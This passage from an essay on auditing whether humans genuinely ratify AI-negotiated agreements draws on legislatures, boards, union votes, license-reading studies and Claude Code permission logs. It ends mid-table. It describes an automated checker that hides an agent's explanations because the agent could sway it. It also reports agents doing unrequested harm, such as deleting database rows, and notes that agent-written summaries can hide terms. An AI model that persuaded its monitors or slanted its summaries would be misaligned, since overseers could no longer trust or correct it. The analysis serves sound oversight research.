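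Russell, Gover and Wollter (2016), in *Does the Executive Dominate the Westminster Legislative Process?*, tested that impression by analyzing 4,361 amendments to 12 government bills and conducting more than 120 interviews. They argue that the usual counts exaggerate both the government's success in making amendments and everyone else's failure. They also argue that these counts overlook Parliament's influence before and after a bill's formal passage, including the influence it has because the government anticipates its reactions.

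To trace a change to its cause, the researchers grouped amendments into "policy strands", a term used in the Nuffield Foundation's project description, *The impact of Parliament on legislation*. A strand consists of amendments at different stages of a bill that concern the same issue. Suppose an opposition member of the House of Lords proposes that a new regulator must publish its decisions. The minister asks for time to consider the idea, and the member withdraws the amendment. At the next stage the minister proposes a similar clause, and it passes. A simple count would include one failed opposition amendment and one successful government amendment, but grouping them as a strand shows a single change that began with the opposition.

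Counts of failed amendments are also misleading because members of Parliament often propose "probing" amendments only to make a minister explain a clause. They may withdraw such an amendment once they have the explanation, so it counts as failed even though it achieved its purpose.

Still, some government amendments do originate with the government. The Institute for Government (2022), a British think tank, reports that governments have been introducing bills before finishing the policy work and more often making substantial changes at late stages, when Parliament has little chance to examine them. The amendment rate can therefore rise even as review weakens. An AI agent that submits rough drafts and keeps correcting them would produce the same pattern.

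Amendments are harder to interpret in authoritarian legislatures. Because these legislatures are supposed to be rubber stamps, researchers have taken substantial amendments to the executive's bills as a sign that legislators have some influence. *Authoritarian Amendments* (Noble, 2020) uses cross-national data and detailed evidence from post-Soviet Russia to propose another explanation, disputes within the executive. Ministries and other factions may not have settled their differences by the end of the cabinet stage, so they continue arguing while the bill is in the legislature. On this account, the legislature's procedures help the executive because they let factions learn what the others are doing and hold them to a collective decision. The text may change a great deal between introduction and adoption without any legislator having caused the change.

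The two studies warn against opposite errors. Counting amendments by proposer at Westminster credits ministers with changes that other members caused, while counting what changed during the legislative stage in Russia can credit legislators with changes that ministries caused. Noble's argument leaves room for Russian legislators to have some influence, but amendments alone are poor evidence of it. To decide a particular case, a researcher has to find out who held the objection first. If a ministry had asked for the same wording before the bill reached the legislature, the legislature probably deserves little credit.

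Companies also have factions. A purchasing department may send an agent's draft for approval even though the legal department dislikes its liability clause, and the lawyers may then get the clause changed during the approval period. The log would show that the contract changed under review, even though the manager who approved it might not have read any of it.

### Objections in the boardroom

Company boards are a useful comparison because a board and its chief executive resemble a principal and a better-informed agent. *What do boards really do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2013) is based on the minutes of 11 Israeli companies in which the state held a large stake. According to their 2011 working paper, the minutes cover one year per company between 2007 and 2009 and run to 4,758 pages. They record 155 board meetings, 247 committee meetings and 2,459 separate decisions or updates, each of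 which Schwartz-Ziv coded by hand.

The boards voted against management's proposal in 0.9 percent of cases and only partly went along with it in another 1.5 percent, for a reported total of 2.5 percent. In 99 percent of cases the board saw a single option. Directors sometimes asked for alternatives, but usually wanted management to say which one it preferred. Disagreement was rarest in cases about the business itself, where the stakes for the company were arguably highest. Boards departed from management's proposal in only 1 percent of those cases, compared with 4.5 percent of cases about personnel and benefits.

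Boards also acted in ways the votes don't record. They asked for more information on 8 percent of issues and took an initiative on 8.1 percent. An initiative could be minor, such as revising a few details of a lease before approving it, or major, such as replacing management's proposal with a new policy. In 63 percent of meetings the board did at least one of these things or voted differently from what the chief executive wanted. That percentage is so much higher partly because each meeting dealt with about six items. A company or a critic could therefore make the same board look active or passive by choosing whether to report the figure per meeting or per vote.

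Two of the boards thought the chief executive's proposed budget was much too large. The first demanded a new budget with deep cuts, and the researchers coded its decision as a departure from management's proposal. At the second company, the chief executive replied that interfering with the budget came close to a vote of no confidence. The directors gave way and approved it, and their vote counts as agreement. They had read the budget and understood what was wrong with it, but they were not willing to refuse it. The definition of genuine ratification requires that willingness, so their approval does not meet it.

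Some decisions never came up for approval. When one company lost a major strategic partner, its chief executive chose the replacement and informed the board. Two meetings later, the board approved the legal papers. An auditor who examined only that approval might conclude that the board had ratified the partnership, when the chief executive had already made the choice. An AI agent could similarly settle the supplier and price, then ask its principal to approve only the written contract.

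Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach acknowledge that they could not observe conversations outside the boardroom. The companies they studied also differ from most others because ministers appointed the directors, whose pay per meeting did not depend on the company's results. The researchers argue that their findings fit earlier interviews with directors of large listed companies, who also preferred to avoid open confrontation with the chief executive.

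### A coding scheme for amendments

Evidence from the court, the parliaments and the boards suggests that, for each change to an AI-negotiated agreement, an auditor should record where the change came from, whether it mattered, whom it helped and whether it lasted.

| Feature | What the coder decides | Possible codes |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Who first raised the objection that led to the change | Ratifier, negotiating agent, other side, someone else in the principal's organization, unclear |
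| Materiality | Whether the change could affect a reasonable decision to approve | Material, minor, wording only |
| Direction | Whether the change leaves the principal better or worse off | Better, worse, mixed, neutral |
| Survival | Whether the change still has its effect in the binding text | Yes, partly, no |

To code a change's origin, the coder should trace the issue back to the earliest objection, as Russell and colleagues did with strands, regardless of who typed the new wording. If the bakery's owner complains about automatic renewal and the agent rewrites page 27, the coder should attribute the change to the owner. An "unclear" code should also be available, because forcing every case into another code would hide the kind of doubt that Walton described.

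Whether a change is material depends on the principal. Moving delivery from Monday to Tuesday is trivial for most buyers but may be material to a bakery that will run out of flour by Monday night. The coder should therefore write down what matters to the principal before looking at the changes. The coder should also record additional information separately, since it may improve the decision without changing the terms.

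A ratifier can also make an agreement worse. The owner might get the renewal clause deleted but accept a 5 percent higher price in return, which is a bad trade if the owner was going to renew anyway. A coder who looked only at the deletion would count it as a success, so coders have to weigh each change against what the principal gave up for it.

Measuring whether a change survives requires comparing the draft with the text that finally binds the principal. The other side may restore a deleted clause in a later round, or undo the deletion's effect elsewhere in the contract. The Institute for Government worries about late amendments, which are the reason to check the final version even when an earlier one passed a careful review.

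The coder should also note whether the change came before or after the agent formally asked for approval. A hypothetical company shows how much these coding decisions can alter the result. Of the 1,000 contracts in its log, 240 changed between the agent's submission and the final signature, a raw rate of 24 percent. In 110 of these, the change only corrected wording or filled in missing information. Of the other 130 changes, the agent or the supplier caused 50, the legal and finance departments caused 45, and the approving manager caused 35. The manager's changes left the company better off in 30 contracts, and the improvement survived in 27 of them. The manager therefore made a lasting improvement to 2.7 percent of all contracts.

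The log also leaves out 15 contracts in which the manager complained in a chat about a draft clause and the agent corrected it before submitting anything. If all 15 corrections were material, helpful and lasting, the manager's share rises to 4.2 percent. The raw figure was too high because it included other people's changes, but removing them initially left a figure that was too low because the count missed corrections made before submission.

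Coders will disagree about some cases, above all about origin. Schwartz-Ziv checked all the board coding at least twice, which makes the standard consistent but does not show whether another reader would have applied it the same way. Having two people code a sample independently can show how much the result depends on judgment.

An amendment rate that passes these checks is better evidence of genuine ratification than a rejection rate, because each material change identifies a term the ratifier would not accept. It provides little evidence about the terms nobody changed. A low rate may also mean that the agent anticipated the ratifier's objections, and a company that knows how the auditor counts amendments can stage them.

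### Union members who reject their own negotiators' deals

Union members usually vote on an agreement as a whole and cannot edit it. If they reject it, their negotiators return to the employer, and any changes can be found by comparing the rejected agreement with the one members later accept.

The most detailed record comes from Simkin (1967), in *Refusals to Ratify Contracts*, an address by the director of the Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service, the US agency that helps unions and employers settle disputes. In fiscal year 1964, members rejected at least one tentative agreement in 8.7 percent of the cases Simkin counted. By fiscal year 1967 the share was 14.2 percent. Burke and Rubin (1973) took up the same concern in *Is Contract Rejection a Major Collective Bargaining Problem?*

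These percentages cover only disputes difficult enough to need a mediator at the bargaining table. They exclude at least 12,000 easier cases a year, so Simkin was sure that the rate for all negotiations was much lower. In his hypothetical example, union X needs a mediator in 20 percent of its negotiations, and its members reject 15 percent of those deals. Union Y needs one in 60 percent, and its members reject 10 percent of those deals. If members reject nothing in the other negotiations, the overall rejection rate is 3 percent for X and 6 percent for Y, although X looks worse in the mediators' statistics. A company that sends only its riskiest AI-negotiated contracts to a manager would distort its rejection rate in the same way.

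Simkin sent mediators a questionnaire asking why members had refused, and received answers for about 80 percent of the 1,937 cases with a rejection in fiscal 1966 and 1967. Mediators could choose several causes. Their most frequent answer was that workers elsewhere had got a better agreement (425 cases), followed by politics within the union (310) and discontent among skilled workers (307). They thought flaws in the ratification procedure were the only or main cause in about 12 percent of cases. A vote against a deal may therefore be a vote against the leaders who negotiated it, and rejections motivated by internal politics are weak evidence that members had weighed the terms.

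Simkin also compared the agreements that members rejected with the ones they finally accepted.

| Final agreement compared with the rejected one | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 209 | 14% |
| Rearranged at no extra cost | 300 | 19% |
| Worth less than one extra cent per hour per year | 212 | 14% |
| Worth one extra cent per hour per year or more | 822 | 53% |

After allowing for cases that mediators had probably misclassified, Simkin estimated that about half of the rejections won members appreciably more money. The power to refuse therefore made a material difference in many cases, but the figures are rough because mediators often had to estimate the cost of benefits themselves. The figures also leave out other kinds of gain, such as a rearranged package that may suit members better at the same cost. Wages played no part in 16 percent of the rejections.

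In the 209 cases without any change, members voted opposite ways on identical terms, which makes it hard to judge whether ratification was genuine. Some members may have learned from the further talks that nothing better was available, which is a sensible reason to change one's mind. In other cases, the first vote may have been badly timed. Mediators reported that some votes were held so soon after the deal that members had no time to understand it, and others so late that a minority had time to organize against it. A second vote on an unchanged agreement tests how stable approval is, but it doesn't show whether members changed their minds after careful thought or from exhaustion.

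Some of the gains from rejection may also not be real. Simkin observed that managers who feared a rejection sometimes held something back for the next round. When they did, members who voted no won only what the employer had been ready to give from the start. In rare cases, union leaders and managers designed a settlement for members to reject, so that serious bargaining could begin afterwards.

Union members still reject deals their negotiators have accepted. In September 2024, 94 percent of voting Boeing machinists rejected an offer. In October, 64 percent rejected a more generous one, with raises of 35 percent over four years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing CEO’s Effort to Rebuild Planemaker Suffers Strike Setback* (2024). The drop is consistent with members voting on the terms, though by October they had also been on strike for weeks. Bloomberg Law's *United Air Flight Attendants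 Reject Higher-Paying Contract* (2025) reports that flight attendants voted 71 percent against a deal that would have raised pay by as much as 45.6 percent over five years.

Simkin noticed that satisfied members tend to stay home while unhappy ones attend, so a rejection can reflect who turned up. Turnout cannot explain the result among New Jersey Transit's locomotive engineers in April 2025. Bloomberg Law's *NJ Transit Workers Move Toward Strike After Contract Rebuff* (2025) reports that 372 of the 460 eligible engineers, or 81 percent, voted against the agreement. Turnout could matter more at the railway CPKC, where the union BLET (2026) announced that over 65 percent had voted no on a turnout of 71 percent, which is somewhat less than half of the membership.

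On December 2, 2026, about 83 percent of a union of professional workers employed by the city of Portland rejected a deal reached the day before. OPB's *Portland union rejects deal, continuing longest strike in city history* (2026) reports that they did so even though the city planned to end strikers' health coverage the next day if there was no contract. One worker objected that the deal did not match those of comparable city unions, which was also the top complaint on Simkin's list almost 60 years earlier.

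These cases don't provide a rejection rate, because reporters cover rejections more than routine approvals. Trains' *Signal workers' union rejects tentative contract agreement* (2025) is unusual in describing the wider round of bargaining. Railroad signal workers voted 52.89 percent against their deal, making their union the first in that national round to reject one.

Headlines also mix up different kinds of refusal. In August 2026 union members at the tractor maker John Deere voted down a contract extension that the autoworkers' union describes as the company's proposal (UAW, 2026). Simkin would have excluded this vote, because a rejection counts as a refusal to ratify only if the union's negotiators had first agreed to the terms. A bakery's log should likewise separate deals that the agent recommended from offers that it merely passed on.

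Union members' votes also depend on what they expect to happen if they reject the contract. Cappelli and Sterling (1988), in *Union Bargaining Decisions and Contract Ratifications*, compared votes across plants on the 1982 and 1984 agreements between the United Auto Workers and car manufacturers. Workers who were more vulnerable to layoffs were more likely to approve, while plants with poor labor relations were more likely to vote no. Two groups that read the same contract equally carefully may therefore approve it at different rates because one would be hurt less if talks broke down. An auditor who compares managers' rejection rates should first check whether the managers had similar alternatives to agreeing.

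Approving terms in advance does not remove this dependence on the other side. In September 2025, Boeing workers near St. Louis approved a contract that their union had drafted without consulting the company. Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Blasts Union Offer After Striking Workers Approved Terms* (2025) reports that Boeing refused to consider it. The vote showed what the members wanted, and a negotiating agent could use such a vote as a mandate, but it was not a ratification because Boeing had not agreed to the terms.

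### Treaties that never come to a vote

Voting records can understate how often a legislature refuses a treaty. In the United States, the president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present to ratify one. The Senate has voted down few treaties, among them the Treaty of Versailles in 1919 and 1920 and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999. It often refuses earlier, before a ratification vote. In July 1997, senators resolved 95 to 0 that the country should not sign a climate agreement that imposed new limits on rich countries without also binding developing ones. The Kyoto Protocol, adopted that December, set limits for rich countries but not developing ones. The Clinton administration signed it in 1998 but never asked the Senate for consent, so the Senate's voting record contains no rejection of it.

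The Senate can also attach conditions, such as reservations that exclude part of a treaty, but these too may originate elsewhere. In 1992 it approved the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights with a set of reservations that the George H. W. Bush administration had proposed. Counting conditions to measure the Senate's influence would wrongly attribute those reservations to the Senate.

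A 2010 British law requires the government to lay most treaties before Parliament for 21 sitting days. If neither house passes a resolution against ratification in that time, the government may ratify. The House of Commons can keep blocking a treaty by passing further resolutions, but Parliament does not have to debate or vote on the treaty and cannot amend its text. Silence therefore counts as consent, as it did under the early European contract rule that DeMott describes. In a system with this default, a rejection rate near zero may mean only that nobody called a vote.

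### What carries over to AI-negotiated agreements

The most useful lesson for AI agents is that measurement should start before the formal decision. Judges, senators and directors often influence a proposal beforehand. An AI agent's principal may do the same by answering a question during the negotiation or objecting to a draft. A company that logs only the final decision will miss this influence.

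Tracing where changes came from should be easier than at Westminster, where Russell and colleagues needed interviews to reconstruct what politicians had wanted. An AI agent can keep a timestamped record of every draft and message. The record also has to identify which changes came from other software. Suppose a company runs a second AI model that checks contracts and rewrites risky clauses before a manager approves them. The company could truthfully report that 24 percent of contracts change during review even if the manager never changes anything, much as disputes within the Russian executive can make the legislature look influential.

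These percentages cannot be applied directly to AI-negotiated agreements. The surveillance court works with legal standards, boards see proposals from a chief executive they chose, and union members may have to strike if they refuse. An AI agent can often reopen talks within minutes. In 61.7 percent of Simkin's rejection cases there was no strike, and refusing meant little more for the union than further meetings and another ballot. Even that takes much more effort than sending a message to an agent. Because asking an agent for changes is so easy, an amendment rate that would indicate strict review by a union or a court might indicate fairly casual review of an agent's work.

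A human negotiator also has a reputation with the ratifier. Government lawyers who mislead the surveillance court will face the same staff the next day, and union leaders who bring back a bad deal may lose the next election. Members who find a long agreement hard to digest, a problem Simkin described as growing, can learn something from how their leaders present it, and a lukewarm recommendation from someone who will have to live with the result is a useful warning. In 454 of 1,520 rejection cases, mediators believed the leaders had not really recommended their own settlement, although Simkin doubted the true number was that high.

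An AI agent has no office to lose, so it can recommend every contract equally strongly. Its developer may care about its reputation, but a bakery that uses the agent once a year has little chance to learn whether its recommendations are reliable. Larger customers could keep a record of how past recommendations turned out. The surveillance court similarly saves its attorneys' analyses and judges' notes, so that a judge considering a renewal knows earlier judges' concerns.

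The chief executive who treated a budget cut as a vote of no confidence got the budget through because the directors did not want to break with the person running the company. An AI agent has no career, so a principal who refuses its deal offends nobody on their own side. Social pressure should therefore suppress fewer objections, unless a human manager has staked their own standing on the agent's success.

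The difference in volume is harder to overcome. The 11 Israeli companies considered 2,459 items in 402 meetings, or about six per meeting. At that pace, a board would need more than 160 meetings to review 1,000 contracts. In the surveillance court, an attorney writes an analysis of each application, and most applications get about a week. Few companies that use negotiating agents will be able to give every contract that much attention. The others will have to either let people review a small share of the contracts properly or ask them to approve every contract faster than any board or court in these records tried to.

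## Usage logs: how long people look and how often they approve

Software that presents an agreement for approval can record when someone opened it, how long the page stayed on the screen and which button they pressed. These logs cover thousands of routine decisions that nobody would write up in meeting minutes, and they record what people do rather than what they say they do. They can show that a review was too short to be thorough, but are much less useful for showing that it was good.

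### Shoppers who do not open the contract

Some of the best evidence on reading times comes from software licenses. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 shoppers at software retailers opened the license, and most who opened it read only a small part.

An earlier working paper, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009), has a smaller sample of 45,091 households and 66 companies but gives the times in more detail. The households had agreed to install software that recorded every web page they visited and how long they stayed. In January 2007 they made 120,545 visits of two or more pages to software retailers and opened a license in 55 of those visits. The median time on the license page was 29 seconds and the mean was 47.7 seconds. The average license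 had 2,277 words, which would take eight to ten minutes to read. Of the 3,534 shoppers who had started to pay, six opened the license at any point in the month.

These shoppers might have learned about the terms elsewhere, so the researchers also checked visits to 25 popular sites that carry product reviews and consumer news. In 148,552 sessions, only three shoppers looked at a page with information about license terms.

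One reader in 1,000 is not a fair forecast of how many people will read an agreement before ratifying it. The researchers excluded companies that made buyers click "I agree" to the license at checkout, so they measured how often people look for a contract that nobody has shown them. A person ratifying an AI-negotiated agreement has at least been asked to decide. The shoppers also could not negotiate, and the median price of a retailer's main product was $64, so they had less reason to read than a bakery owner with a three-year flour contract. The reading times may carry over better, because they come from shoppers who chose to open the contract, and half of those shoppers still left within 29 seconds.

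The study tested the "informed minority" argument that a few careful buyers can protect everyone else. If a seller can't tell which buyers read the terms, and bad terms would drive away enough of those who do, it will offer good terms to everyone. This is a form of anticipated reaction across a whole market. Bakos and colleagues estimated that about 20 percent of buyers would have to read the license before a seller would profit from including a year of maintenance and support. The actual share was around 0.1 percent. The argument is probably even weaker for agreements that AI agents negotiate one at a time, because the mill can offer better terms to only the bakeries that check.

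People may also open a contract without basing their decision on it. Marotta-Wurgler, in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, used browsing data to compare shoppers who had read licenses of different quality, and found that they were equally likely to buy the software however one-sided the license was. Some may have missed the bad terms, in which case their approval of those terms would have been a rubber stamp. Others may have noticed the terms and wanted the software anyway. Their approval could still have been genuine, because even worse terms might have put them off.

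### What review time can rule out

Review time is better evidence that someone didn't read an agreement than that they did. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute. At 400 words a page, the bakery's 30-page contract has 12,000 words and takes about 50 minutes to read. An owner who approves it after four minutes has had time to read about 950 words, or 8 percent of the text.

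More generally, a person who reads v words per minute for T minutes can cover at most a fraction v × T / N of a contract with N words. Reading speeds vary, but not nearly enough for the owner to have read the whole contract in four minutes. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words per minute, and even at 300 the contract takes 40 minutes. Finishing it in four would require reading 3,000 words per minute. Brysbaert also found no evidence that people can switch between several reading speeds, apart from the difference between reading a text and scanning it.

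An owner who knows that renewal clauses cause trouble can search the file for "renew" and find page 27 within seconds. Four minutes therefore rules out a full reading but not a competent search for a few known dangers. It is much stronger evidence that the owner didn't consider a clause when they had no reason to look for it.

A log of the time spent on each page is more informative than a log of total time. An owner who reads from the beginning at average speed reaches page 22, which contains the quarterly price adjustments, after about 35 minutes and page 27 after about 44. If the log shows that neither page was displayed, the owner cannot have read those clauses in that file, however long it was open.

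By comparison, a 50-minute review does not show whether the approval was genuine. The owner may have opened the contract and left to take bread out of the oven, read every word without understanding how the renewal worked, or understood it fully and approved because the flour was about to run out. Only the last case meets the condition of attention, and in that case the owner had no tolerable alternative.

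A short review can also be adequate. The owner might refuse a contract after ten seconds because the price on the first page is too high, and no later clause could change that decision. They might have read a draft the week before or paid a lawyer to read it, or the contract might be last year's with three marked changes. An auditor should therefore add up the time everyone spent reviewing for the principal, across all drafts, and compare it with the number of words that were new to them. If the total is still far too short to read the new text, the approval cannot have depended on most of it.

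### Claims denied in 1.2 seconds

Review times at the American health insurer Cigna give especially clear evidence of sign-off without real review. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that the company used an algorithm to find claims in which the test or treatment was not on its list of those accepted for the patient's diagnosis. Cigna's doctors then signed the denials in batches. According to internal documents, they denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

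A person can read about five words in 1.2 seconds. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 decisions take 100 hours. The 1.2 seconds is only an average, because the doctors did not look at the claims one by one. A former Cigna doctor said that it took ten seconds to submit 50 of them. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete", said that the system existed to speed up payments, and said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them.

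If the figures are right, the doctors could not have based their approvals on the patients' files. The denials may still have been correct. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said it only identified claims that Cigna had a right to refuse. Checking that would require reviewing the claims. One patient, Nick van Terheyden, appealed the denial of a $350 vitamin D test and won when an outside doctor judged the test medically necessary. But Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal, so appeals would have revealed only a small share of any mistakes.

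The case also makes rejection rates harder to interpret. Cigna's doctors refused hundreds of thousands of claims by approving an algorithm's recommendations, all of which were to refuse, and someone counting refusals might mistake this for strict review. A manager who signs whatever an AI screening tool recommends could likewise reject a third of all contracts without reading any. Insurance rules in many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it for medical reasons, and courts and regulators must decide whether signatures like those of Cigna's doctors are enough.

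### When the reviewer reads an AI summary

The bakery's half-page summary has perhaps 200 words and takes less than a minute to read. Four minutes is plenty, so the time test no longer reveals a problem. The owner may have carefully read everything the agent showed them and still know nothing about page 27.

Suppose a contract contains ten bad terms and the summary accurately describes six of them. An owner who relies on the summary and objects to all six has a catch rate of 60 percent. For an owner who relies on the summary, the catch rate is the share of bad terms that the summary accurately describes, multiplied by the share of those that the owner objects to. Review time is evidence only about the second share. To estimate the first, an auditor has to compare a sample of summaries with their contracts, which requires no data about the owners.

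If the negotiating agent wrote the summary, it controls what the owner sees of its work. Anthropic dealt with a similar problem in Claude Code, an agent that writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated checker that decides whether each risky action may go ahead. The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, because the agent might use them to talk it into a bad decision. When Anthropic included both the explanations and the results returned by the agent's tools, the checker did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what users wanted.

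That result concerns an AI reviewer, but people may be just as easy to sway. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. It also cites studies in which users mistook fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, for signs of accuracy. A well-written summary might therefore make an owner less likely to open the contract.

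A useful log would separately record the time an owner spends on the summary and on the contract, and show when the owner follows a link from one to the other. Total time alone would not distinguish an owner who spends one minute on the summary and three on the clauses behind it from one who spends all four minutes on the summary.

### Permission prompts in Claude Code

The richest logs of people approving an AI agent's work come from software development. In its manual mode, Claude Code asks the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93 percent of these prompts. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97 percent. By contrast, users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval.

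Permission prompts differ from negotiated agreements because there is no other side with its own interests, and each prompt usually covers one small step rather than a complete set of obligations. Anthropic also published these figures to support replacing the prompts with its automated checker as the default on most of its subscription plans. The high approval rate was part of its argument that manual review had become a habit.

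Anthropic gives two explanations for the 97 percent approval rate. Most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands that a careful user would approve too. But the company also thinks such a high rate suggests that many users click by reflex. It calls the underlying problem approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues also describe users who find themselves approving one prompt after another so that the agent can continue. Theirs is a position paper, however, and draws on other people's research and developers' own accounts.

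The log fits both explanations, just as the same rejection rate fitted both a vigilant ratifier and a random one. Only someone who knows which commands were dangerous can tell a careful user from one who refuses 3% of prompts at random.

The rise from 93 to 97 percent could likewise be due to a better agent or more careless users. Neither post describes its sample, so the rise could also be due to a change in who was using the product or which commands still required approval.

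The 39 percent for plans does show that Claude Code's users are willing to refuse. Anthropic reads it as a sign that they examine plans more closely than commands, which is plausible because a plan is written in ordinary language and arrives before the work has begun. However, plans may also be wrong more often. A user can also reject a safe plan because they had a different approach in mind, and rejecting it may be the easiest way to get it revised, so some of those rejections are probably closer to amendments than to refusals.

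A negotiated agreement is more like a plan than a command, so people might examine one complete deal more closely than 40 clauses in 40 separate prompts. This is uncertain, because a contract is usually longer than a plan for a coding task and harder to change.

### Decisions that leave no record

Approval rates exclude actions that users are no longer asked to approve. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt. For 5 percent of users, the rule covered any command, and another 43 percent had rules broad enough to have nearly the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

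If an agent takes 1,000 actions and a standing rule covers 600 of them, a user who refuses 12 of the 400 that still trigger a prompt has rejected 3 percent of prompts but 1.2 percent of actions. If the rule covers routine commands, the remaining prompts will be riskier than average, so a 97 percent approval rate for them is more worrying than the same rate for all 1,000 actions.

Principals can also give a negotiating agent standing permission, such as telling it to accept any renewal from an existing supplier. This may be sensible, but it keeps those renewals out of the approval log. An auditor should therefore count all the agreements that bind the principal, not only those that somebody clicked to approve.

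Because approval rates are ambiguous, Anthropic has tried looking at what users let through. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that allowed this use of their data. The agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automated checker.

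These figures suggest that people approve dangerous actions they did not want, but do not measure how often people catch such actions. Flagged sessions are not typical, and the figures leave out actions that users refused, because those did no harm. Users also chose their own modes, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing different work. A planted test avoids most of these problems, and Anthropic ran one with 1,053 paid testers.

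### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

People can also supervise an agent by watching it and stepping in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how supervision changes as Claude Code users gain experience. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

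Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent but have changed how they do it. New users who approve each step have little need to interrupt, because they can refuse the next prompt, while experienced users let the agent work and intervene when something goes wrong. If Anthropic is right, an auditor who looked only at approvals would mistake better supervision for neglect.

Interruptions are suggestive evidence at best that users check an agent's work. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that interruption rates are low, with even experienced users leaving more than 90 percent of turns alone. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, which is real supervision. But 17 percent of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or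 doing too much, and another 7 percent because the user already had enough help to go on alone. A user can interrupt for either of these last two reasons without having checked the agent's work.

Fewer interventions do not prove neglect, because a better agent needs less correction. Among Anthropic's own employees, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. People also trust a better agent more, whether or not that trust is justified for the next task, and this would reduce interventions too.

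Supervision of this kind would suit a negotiation while the talks are still open. The bakery's owner could follow the exchange with the mill and stop the agent when it starts to concede on renewal, but it is too late to interrupt once the agent has accepted binding terms. Mistakes in coding are easier to undo. About half of the actions agents took through Anthropic's public API were in software engineering, and Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of all the actions were irreversible. Developers who expect to be able to undo a mistake can reasonably approve quickly, but that reason doesn't apply to a principal approving a three-year contract.

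### Review when the volume triples

AI agents also increase the amount of work that people have to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before it becomes part of the product.

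The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew only to 1.5 times its earlier level, so the average reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
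| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Reviewers handled the extra work mostly by approving more of it without comment, which suggests that they had a fixed amount of attention to give. A silent approval may still follow a careful reading that found no problems, but it seems unlikely that the need for comments stopped growing just as the number of changes tripled.

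The share of pull requests with a written human comment almost halved, but the usual indicators would not have shown this. The share that were never merged rose from 9 to 15 percent, and an auditor who treated these as refusals might have concluded that review had become stricter.

Elapsed time would have been misleading as well. Pull requests written with AI took about 20 percent longer to get from their first human review to a decision than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. He and colleagues attribute the delay to a bottleneck, since the number of review rounds did not increase. A contract can likewise sit in a manager's inbox for three days without being reviewed for that long. Later, as more pull requests bypassed commented review, the company's overall turnaround times fell, although pull requests that received comments still took longer than before the surge.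 Average turnaround can therefore fall because fewer items are getting a proper review, even if reviewers are not working faster.

As review became thinner, the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly. The AI reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for, but reversals are a crude measure that misses many defects and anything that makes the code harder to maintain. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly. Problems in contracts would be even harder to spot early, because the bakery's renewal clause does no harm until the third year. The evidence also comes from a single company, which had an unusually strong commitment to AI and a public target that rewarded output.

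A firm that lets AI agents negotiate its contracts can expect similar pressure, and it can apply the reading-time test to its whole workload. If it signs 1,000 contracts a year, each with 12,000 new words, reading them all once takes about 840 hours. If its managers together spend 100 hours a year on review, they can read at most 12 percent of the text, whatever the log shows for any single contract.

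He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may go through without human review. The firm could use its 100 hours to read 119 contracts in full and let the agent conclude the other 881 within limits its managers set beforehand. It would have 119 approvals that might be genuine and 881 agreements made under an open mandate. If it instead asks its managers to approve every contract, they will have six minutes for each, and the log will show 1,000 human approvals.

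## Comprehension tests: what people understand of the terms they accept

A tester has to ask people what a contract says, because the time they spent reviewing it does not show whether they understood it. The score is usually the share of questions they answer correctly, but the same person can score well or badly on the same clause depending on how the tester asks.

### Recalling, recognizing and applying a term

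Suppose page 19 of the bakery's flour contract contains an indemnity clause, one side's promise to cover certain losses of the other. If anyone brings a claim against the mill over goods made with its flour, the bakery must pay the mill's losses and legal costs, up to $40,000 per claim. The bakery owes nothing if the mill does not notify it in writing within 30 days of learning of the claim. A tester could test the owner's understanding of this clause at three levels.

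| Level | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
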